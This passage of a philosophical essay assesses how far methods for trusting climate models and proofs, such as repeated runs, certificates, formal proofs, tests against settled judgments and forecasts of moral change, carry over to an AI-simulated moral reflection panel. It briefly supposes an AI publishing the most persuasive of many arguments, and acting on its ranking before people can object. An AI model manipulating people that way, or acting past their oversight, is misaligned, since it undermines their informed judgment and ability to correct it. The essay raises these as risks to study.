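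The teams could borrow a method from climate scientists, who compare many runs when they change compilers. Suppose each team runs its panel 200 times with slightly different starting conditions. If policy B wins 140 times for one team and 138 times for the other, the programs probably behave alike. If it wins 140 times for one and 70 for the other, the programs differ in some important way, and the teams can look for it. Reprogramming carries over only in part as a source of trust, because a difference in results might come from a bug or just from a different way of modeling people.

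Such runs could also expose a gap in the specification. If policy B wins only 140 of 200 runs, the panel may have no single policy it "would" rank first, and someone has to decide whether 70 percent is enough.

Cryptographic proofs of correct execution need only an exactly defined program that someone actually runs. They work the same way whatever the program computes, so they carry over fully to a simulated panel. An official could confirm, without repeating the simulation, that nobody had changed a vote or skipped three centuries of simulated time.

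If the AI only estimates the result, there is no simulation to certify. A certificate could show that the AI's forecasting program ran correctly, but a weather program can run correctly and still predict the wrong weather. The AI could avoid this problem by proving what the panel would conclude, as we can prove the last digit of 7<sup>1000</sup>. Such a proof seems unlikely for twelve modeled brains that influence one another for a thousand years.

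### Proving and reading the specification

A formal proof can show that a program has some property for every input, provided people can state the property exactly. They could do this for parts of the panel, and programmers could then prove, for example, that the program declares B the winner only if B gets more than half the votes, and that no message from the AI reaches the members. If the procedure defines the right answer, a proof that the whole program meets its specification would carry over almost completely, leaving only the inputs and the hardware to check separately.

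If the right answer doesn't depend on the panel, programmers would also have to prove that the panel's reflection leads toward that answer, which would require an exact statement of what makes one policy better than another. Anyone who had such a statement could apply it to the forests without the panel. In that case, formal proof carries over only in part.

Someone also has to judge the specification. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, but that the program may poorly match what people intended. People could judge the statement of the Riemann hypothesis quickly because it was two lines long and used terms that experts had already vetted.

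June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a computer program that specifies idealized values. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. It works out how each person's brain makes decisions, then what that person would value if they better met their own standards for deciding. A further rule combines everyone's values into one goal.

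This specification's program is harder to check than its outline. The full version of the outline given in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* has about 4,800 words, which a person could read in 20 minutes. Ku reports that about 42 percent of the program's procedures have automated tests, generally the easier ones, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Writing the tests exposed more bugs, most of them minor. Ku expects that the untested parts contain others and would like more people to look.

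A harder problem is that readers may disagree about what the terms mean. Ku's definition requires better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". In a discussion of the summary, a reader asked how anyone could assess how unrelated or how large a distortion is. People might disagree, for example, about whether the novel that turns altruists into egoists distorts their values. Readers could test Mathlib's zeta function by deriving familiar facts from it, but people agree on few comparable facts about distortion.

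In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues more generally that no formal statement of values can by itself keep an increasingly capable AI reliably aligned. He relies partly on David Hume's point that facts about behavior don't entail conclusions about what anyone ought to do, and partly on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are plural and have no common measure.

Hume's point shows that a specification of reflection needs at least one moral assumption, such as that people's considered wishes matter. Readers can examine that assumption and may accept it. Berlin's view is a bigger obstacle to vetting. If he is right, two readers could agree on exactly what a specification means and still disagree about how it weighs honesty against kindness.

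Reading the specification therefore partly carries over. Readers can find places where the program doesn't do what its author meant. But they can't vet it as they did the Riemann hypothesis, because they would also have to agree on which kinds of reflection are good.

### Settled moral judgments as a test

Climate modelers test their code on problems with known solutions. If the procedure defines the right answer, researchers could similarly ask twelve real people to discuss a question for a weekend and compare their conclusions with those of the simulated panel. This would test how well the simulation models people over a weekend, but a thousand years is about 180,000 times as long.

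If the right answer does not depend on the panel, researchers could instead ask the panel about moral questions that now seem settled, such as whether slavery was wrong. This test resembles a hindcast and is useful only if we know the answers independently of the procedure.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, raised a similar problem about the intuitions philosophers use to test their theories. Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that Cummins compared these intuitions to Galileo's telescope. When critics asked whether the mountains it showed on the moon were artifacts, the right response was to point it at something of known size and shape. Cummins argued that nobody can usefully check intuitions this way. Testing them on cases where everyone already agrees is pointless. A complete theory of the subject would provide a test,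 but anyone who had one wouldn't need intuitions.

Irikefe replies that this standard is too strict because eyesight would fail it too. An eye doctor relies on her own eyes to test a patient's, and whoever tested her eyes relied on their own. He argues that philosophers can already meet a looser standard proposed by Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, although Weinberg's group doubted that any available method was good enough yet.

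If Irikefe is right, the test on slavery has some value but may not tell us much about parasites. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that people tested the telescope on objects such as towers, not on mountains on the moon. Galileo's opponents could object that it might work differently on distant objects. Testing on slavery is like testing the telescope on a tower, while judging the treatment of wild animals is like looking at the moon. Spacecraft eventually settled the question about the moon, but nobody knows of a comparable way to confirm the panel's ranking.

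Passing the test means even less if designers used the same judgments to build the procedure. A procedure that answers moral questions by tossing a coin has one chance in 64 of getting six yes-or-no questions right. But designers who try a hundred such procedures have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. If they keep that one, its perfect score comes from their selection, much as a climate model's match to the data used to tune it comes from the tuning.

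Designers could withhold some questions until the procedure is finished, but the panel's members would still know the accepted answers. Twelve people from 2026 almost certainly believe that slavery is wrong. If they still believe it after a thousand years of reflection, we learn that reflection didn't destroy the belief, but not whether it could have led a slaveholder to it.

Philosophers have debated a similar circularity in reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people using the method start from their considered judgments, those made in circumstances suited to moral thinking, and then look for general principles that might fit them. Critics say the method may simply organize people's prejudices.

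*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* responds that considered judgments have some credibility from the start, and that people can remove bias by consulting background theories and the beliefs of others. Baumberger and Brun similarly require that enough of the resulting commitments be credible for reasons other than how well they fit together. These are good reasons to let the panel start from considered judgments, but judgments that have already shaped the panel's conclusions can't also independently test them.

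The judgments might also share an error. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that anyone trying to align AI must take seriously the possibility that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable. For instance, it may have favored caring more about relatives than strangers, whether or not relatives matter more. If the test questions contain a mistake like this, a procedure will score better by repeating it.

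Matching settled judgments carries over in part, mainly as a way to reject bad procedures. If the panel approved of torturing animals for fun, officials would have good reason to ignore its advice about parasites. But people might reject a good procedure because they can't yet appreciate its conclusion, as with Yudkowsky's Last Judge, so even a mismatch can be hard to interpret.

### Predicting moral change

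Hansen's Pinatubo forecast was strong evidence because the temperatures he predicted hadn't occurred yet. Researchers have made forecasts of moral opinion that come close to this standard.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast the latest results of the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, before their release, and predicted further changes up to 2030. Their theory is that an opinion tends to spread if it has an "argument advantage", meaning that people can justify it better with widely accepted kinds of argument.

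Stockholm University, describing an earlier study of 74 issues, gives the example of same-sex marriage. Supporters appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity, and opinion has moved quickly toward the supporters. Opinion on euthanasia has changed slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

The researchers measure argument advantage by asking people to take a position and then choose, from a list, the arguments that support each side. The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden reports that on 102 issues, forecasts based on this measure were more accurate than forecasts that extrapolated from past trends or assumed no change. This is an external check, but it is weaker than 102 separate successes would be, because one general shift in American opinion could affect many issues at once.

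The forecasts also test only what people come to believe. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports support for this from an experiment that gave 375 people arguments about nine issues.

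In a country where arguments about purity persuaded everyone, the same method might correctly predict that opinion would move in the opposite direction. A forecast can therefore succeed whether opinion is moving toward the moral truth or away from it. Morality may be mainly about care and fairness, in which case arguments of those kinds would tend to lead people the right way, but that is a moral judgment the forecasts don't test.

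Older texts could provide a longer test. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. One challenge was to use the earlier models to predict the values of the later ones. The highest score, 31.7, went to a method that kept learning the latest preferences without forecasting. The best method that extrapolated trends scored 31.3. With a different training technique, extrapolating scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they don't settle whether extrapolating is better than learning the latest preferences.

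Information about later moral changes may also have leaked into this test's "13th-century" model, because all the models were versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Qiu and colleagues found that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The scoring also counts closeness to later values as progress, so it would reward a method for predicting a moral decline.

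A model that has never seen modern text would allow a cleaner test. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a language model trained only on text published before 1930, to study how people today see the past. The paper explains that telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers could also let a model like Talkie reflect on moral questions and see whether it reached conclusions that became common after 1930.

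A success would be impressive, but Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Predicting later opinion also wouldn't show that the opinion was right. If the right answer is independent of the panel, a record of predicting opinion doesn't carry over unless we also assume that opinion tends to improve.

The record is more useful if the procedure defines the right answer, because the AI then only has to predict what twelve people would come to believe. But the record carries over only in part, because a few years of public debate are a poor guide to a thousand years of idealized reflection.

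### Agreement between versions

If the procedure defines the right answer and 97 of 100 reasonable versions of it rank B first, the choice of version hardly matters. Agreement between versions is an even better reason for trust here than it is with climate models, because there is no outside fact that all the versions could get wrong.

If the right answer is independent of the panel, the versions provide strong evidence only if their errors are mostly separate. With an error correlation of 0.5, 30 climate models are about as useful as two independent ones. Versions of the panel could share errors for many reasons. Their designers may have read the same philosophers and used the same brain data, and natural selection shaped all the panel's members.

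Choosing different members may not help much. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. Designers who look for people with good moral judgment may therefore choose people who already share their theory, and the resulting agreement will partly reflect that choice.

The direction of a suspected bias also matters. Suppose evolution left people caring too little about wild animals, because doing so rarely helped our ancestors survive. That bias would favor policy A, which leaves the animals alone. If all the versions ranked A first, the bias could explain their agreement. It can't explain why they agree on B, though another shared error might, such as too much confidence in human intervention. Agreement carries over in part as a source of trust, and it is more persuasive when it goes against biases we have reason to suspect.

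### Arguments that people can follow

Mathematicians sometimes turn an unreadable proof into one they can follow, as Lei and Ren did for OpenAI's result about fluid flow. This works if a shorter argument exists and readers can judge its steps themselves. Moral arguments can also be short. After a thousand years, the panel might produce a ten-page case for treating the animals. Readers who found it sound would have a reason to support B that didn't depend on trusting the simulation.

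For the same reason, it wouldn't matter whether anyone had run the simulation. If the AI only estimates the panel's conclusion, it can still write an argument for B, and readers can judge that argument on its merits. It might not be the argument the panel would have given, just as OpenAI's Lean proof didn't always follow the written proof.

Ethics, however, has no kernel to reject a bad step. An argument may persuade readers because it appeals to something they care about, even if it leaves out something more important. An AI that published the most persuasive of a thousand versions would increase this risk. People could reduce it by also asking for the best case for policy A and letting critics of both policies respond. A conclusion very far from present values might also have no explanation that people today could understand.

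Being able to follow the reasons may matter more in ethics than in other subjects. Davia and Palmira discuss a puzzle about this, raised by Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Nobody objects if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him so, but something seems wrong if John believes that eating meat is permissible only because a moral expert told him so.

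Davia and Palmira note that the suspicion disappears when the expert's only advantage is knowing more facts or being less biased. John can reasonably ask a friend which charity saves the most lives, or ask a colleague to grade a student who annoys him. They explain the suspicion that remains in other cases by comparing those cases to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

By that account, the official might reasonably defer to the panel, whose members have had a thousand years to learn and to overcome their biases, but only if that time improved their judgment. She is trying to find out whether it did, and an argument she can follow would give her some independent evidence. Simplification therefore carries over in part, and it may be the most useful check when the AI only estimates the panel's answer.

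### How the verdicts compare

Checks on the run are most useful if the procedure defines the right answer, because any faithful run then gives the correct answer. A readable argument for B is more useful if the right answer is independent of the procedure, because a good argument is evidence about whether B is better but doesn't prove that the panel would choose it.

| Source of trust | Condition that made it work | If the procedure defines the right answer | If the right answer is independent | If the AI only estimates the output |
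|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and independent reprogramming | An exact task, with faults that the runs don't share | Repetition carries over; reprogramming does in part | In part: tests only the run | In part: tests whether estimates agree |
| Certificates of correct execution | Someone runs an exactly defined program | Carries over | In part: tests only the run | Does not carry over to the panel's answer |
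| Formal proof | People can state the property exactly | Carries over | In part: can't show that reflection leads to the truth | In part: may settle a few easy questions |
| Reading the specification | Short statement in terms that experts share | In part: key terms are contested | In part: key terms are contested | In part: the same specification needs vetting |
| Cases with known answers | Answers that didn't shape the procedure | In part: short deliberations only | In part: mainly exposes bad procedures | In part: only answers that real people can give |
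| Record of successful prediction | Later events could show a forecast was wrong | In part: tests ordinary opinion | Does not, unless opinion tends to improve | In part: tests forecasts of ordinary opinion |
| Agreement between versions | Mostly separate errors | Carries over: the choice of version matters little | In part: versions may share biases | In part: similar AIs may share errors |
| Later simplification | People can judge each step themselves | In part: doesn't show what the panel would choose | In part: a persuasive step can be wrong | In part: the argument can be judged without a run |

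### Is a partly checked value good enough to use?

Wendy Parker's standard for climate models, adequacy for purpose, suggests that an official needs to know whether the panel's ranking is good enough for a particular decision, not whether the panel is right about everything. Some decisions require much less of the ranking than others.

Suppose the government could first treat the animals in one forest and stop if the results were bad. If this trial would do as much good if B is the better policy as harm if it isn't, it is worth running when B is more than 50 percent likely to be better. Treating every forest at once might be irreversible and do five times as much harm if B is worse as good if B is better. The government would then need to be more than 5/6, or about 83 percent, sure of B for the expected good to exceed the expected harm. Weak evidence could therefore justify the trial but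 not the national program.

The official should also compare the panel with her other options. Without the panel, she would probably rely on a committee that meets for a few afternoons, and nobody can check a committee's moral conclusions against known answers either. If the panel's specification is public and its run has a certificate, she may know more about how the panel reached its answer than about how a committee would reach one.

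She can also treat the panel's report as a list of claims to check. If the panel favors B partly because it expects few treated animals to starve later, ecologists can measure this in the trial forest. If the panel offers a moral argument that nobody had considered, citizens can debate it. The panel then only has to produce ideas worth checking, which it can do even if many of its conclusions are wrong.

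However, most of the available checks may not test what the official most needs to know. In one procedure, reflection might gradually remove people's prejudices, while in another it might only give them cleverer arguments for those prejudices. Both procedures could run without faults, follow their specifications, condemn slavery and agree with closely related versions of themselves.

If both procedures would pass these checks equally easily, passing doesn't show which one the official has. Say she initially thinks each procedure is equally likely, and that A and B are equally likely to be better. If the good procedure is right 90 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent, then after the panel votes for B, her probability that B is better is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent. The ranking would then not support even the small trial, and more checks of the same kind wouldn't help.

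People would also be most tempted to rely on the panel where these checks are weakest. Its conclusions add little when they match what nearly everyone thinks, and when they differ, critics will call them errors and defenders will call them insights. Cummins made a similar complaint about intuitions, which he said philosophers could calibrate only when they no longer needed them.

Repeated use could weaken the checks further. Qiu and colleagues worry about a loop in which AI learns people's values and then reinforces them, locking mistakes in place. Suppose the government follows the panel's advice on fifty small questions, and citizens come to share its outlook. That change in values could be very hard to reverse, even though each decision is reversible. When researchers build the next panel from those citizens, it will probably agree with the first, but partly because the first panel influenced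 them.

The case for limited use seems stronger when the official treats the panel as a source of claims and arguments, because others can check these without knowing how the panel works. Ecologists can test whether treated animals starve, and critics can attack a published argument. The case against seems stronger when the ranking itself is supposed to settle the matter, especially if the AI acts on it before anyone can object. A good argument and one ecologist's doubts might justify a trial in one forest, but a certificate and a hundred agreeing versions would not be enough to treat every forest in the country.
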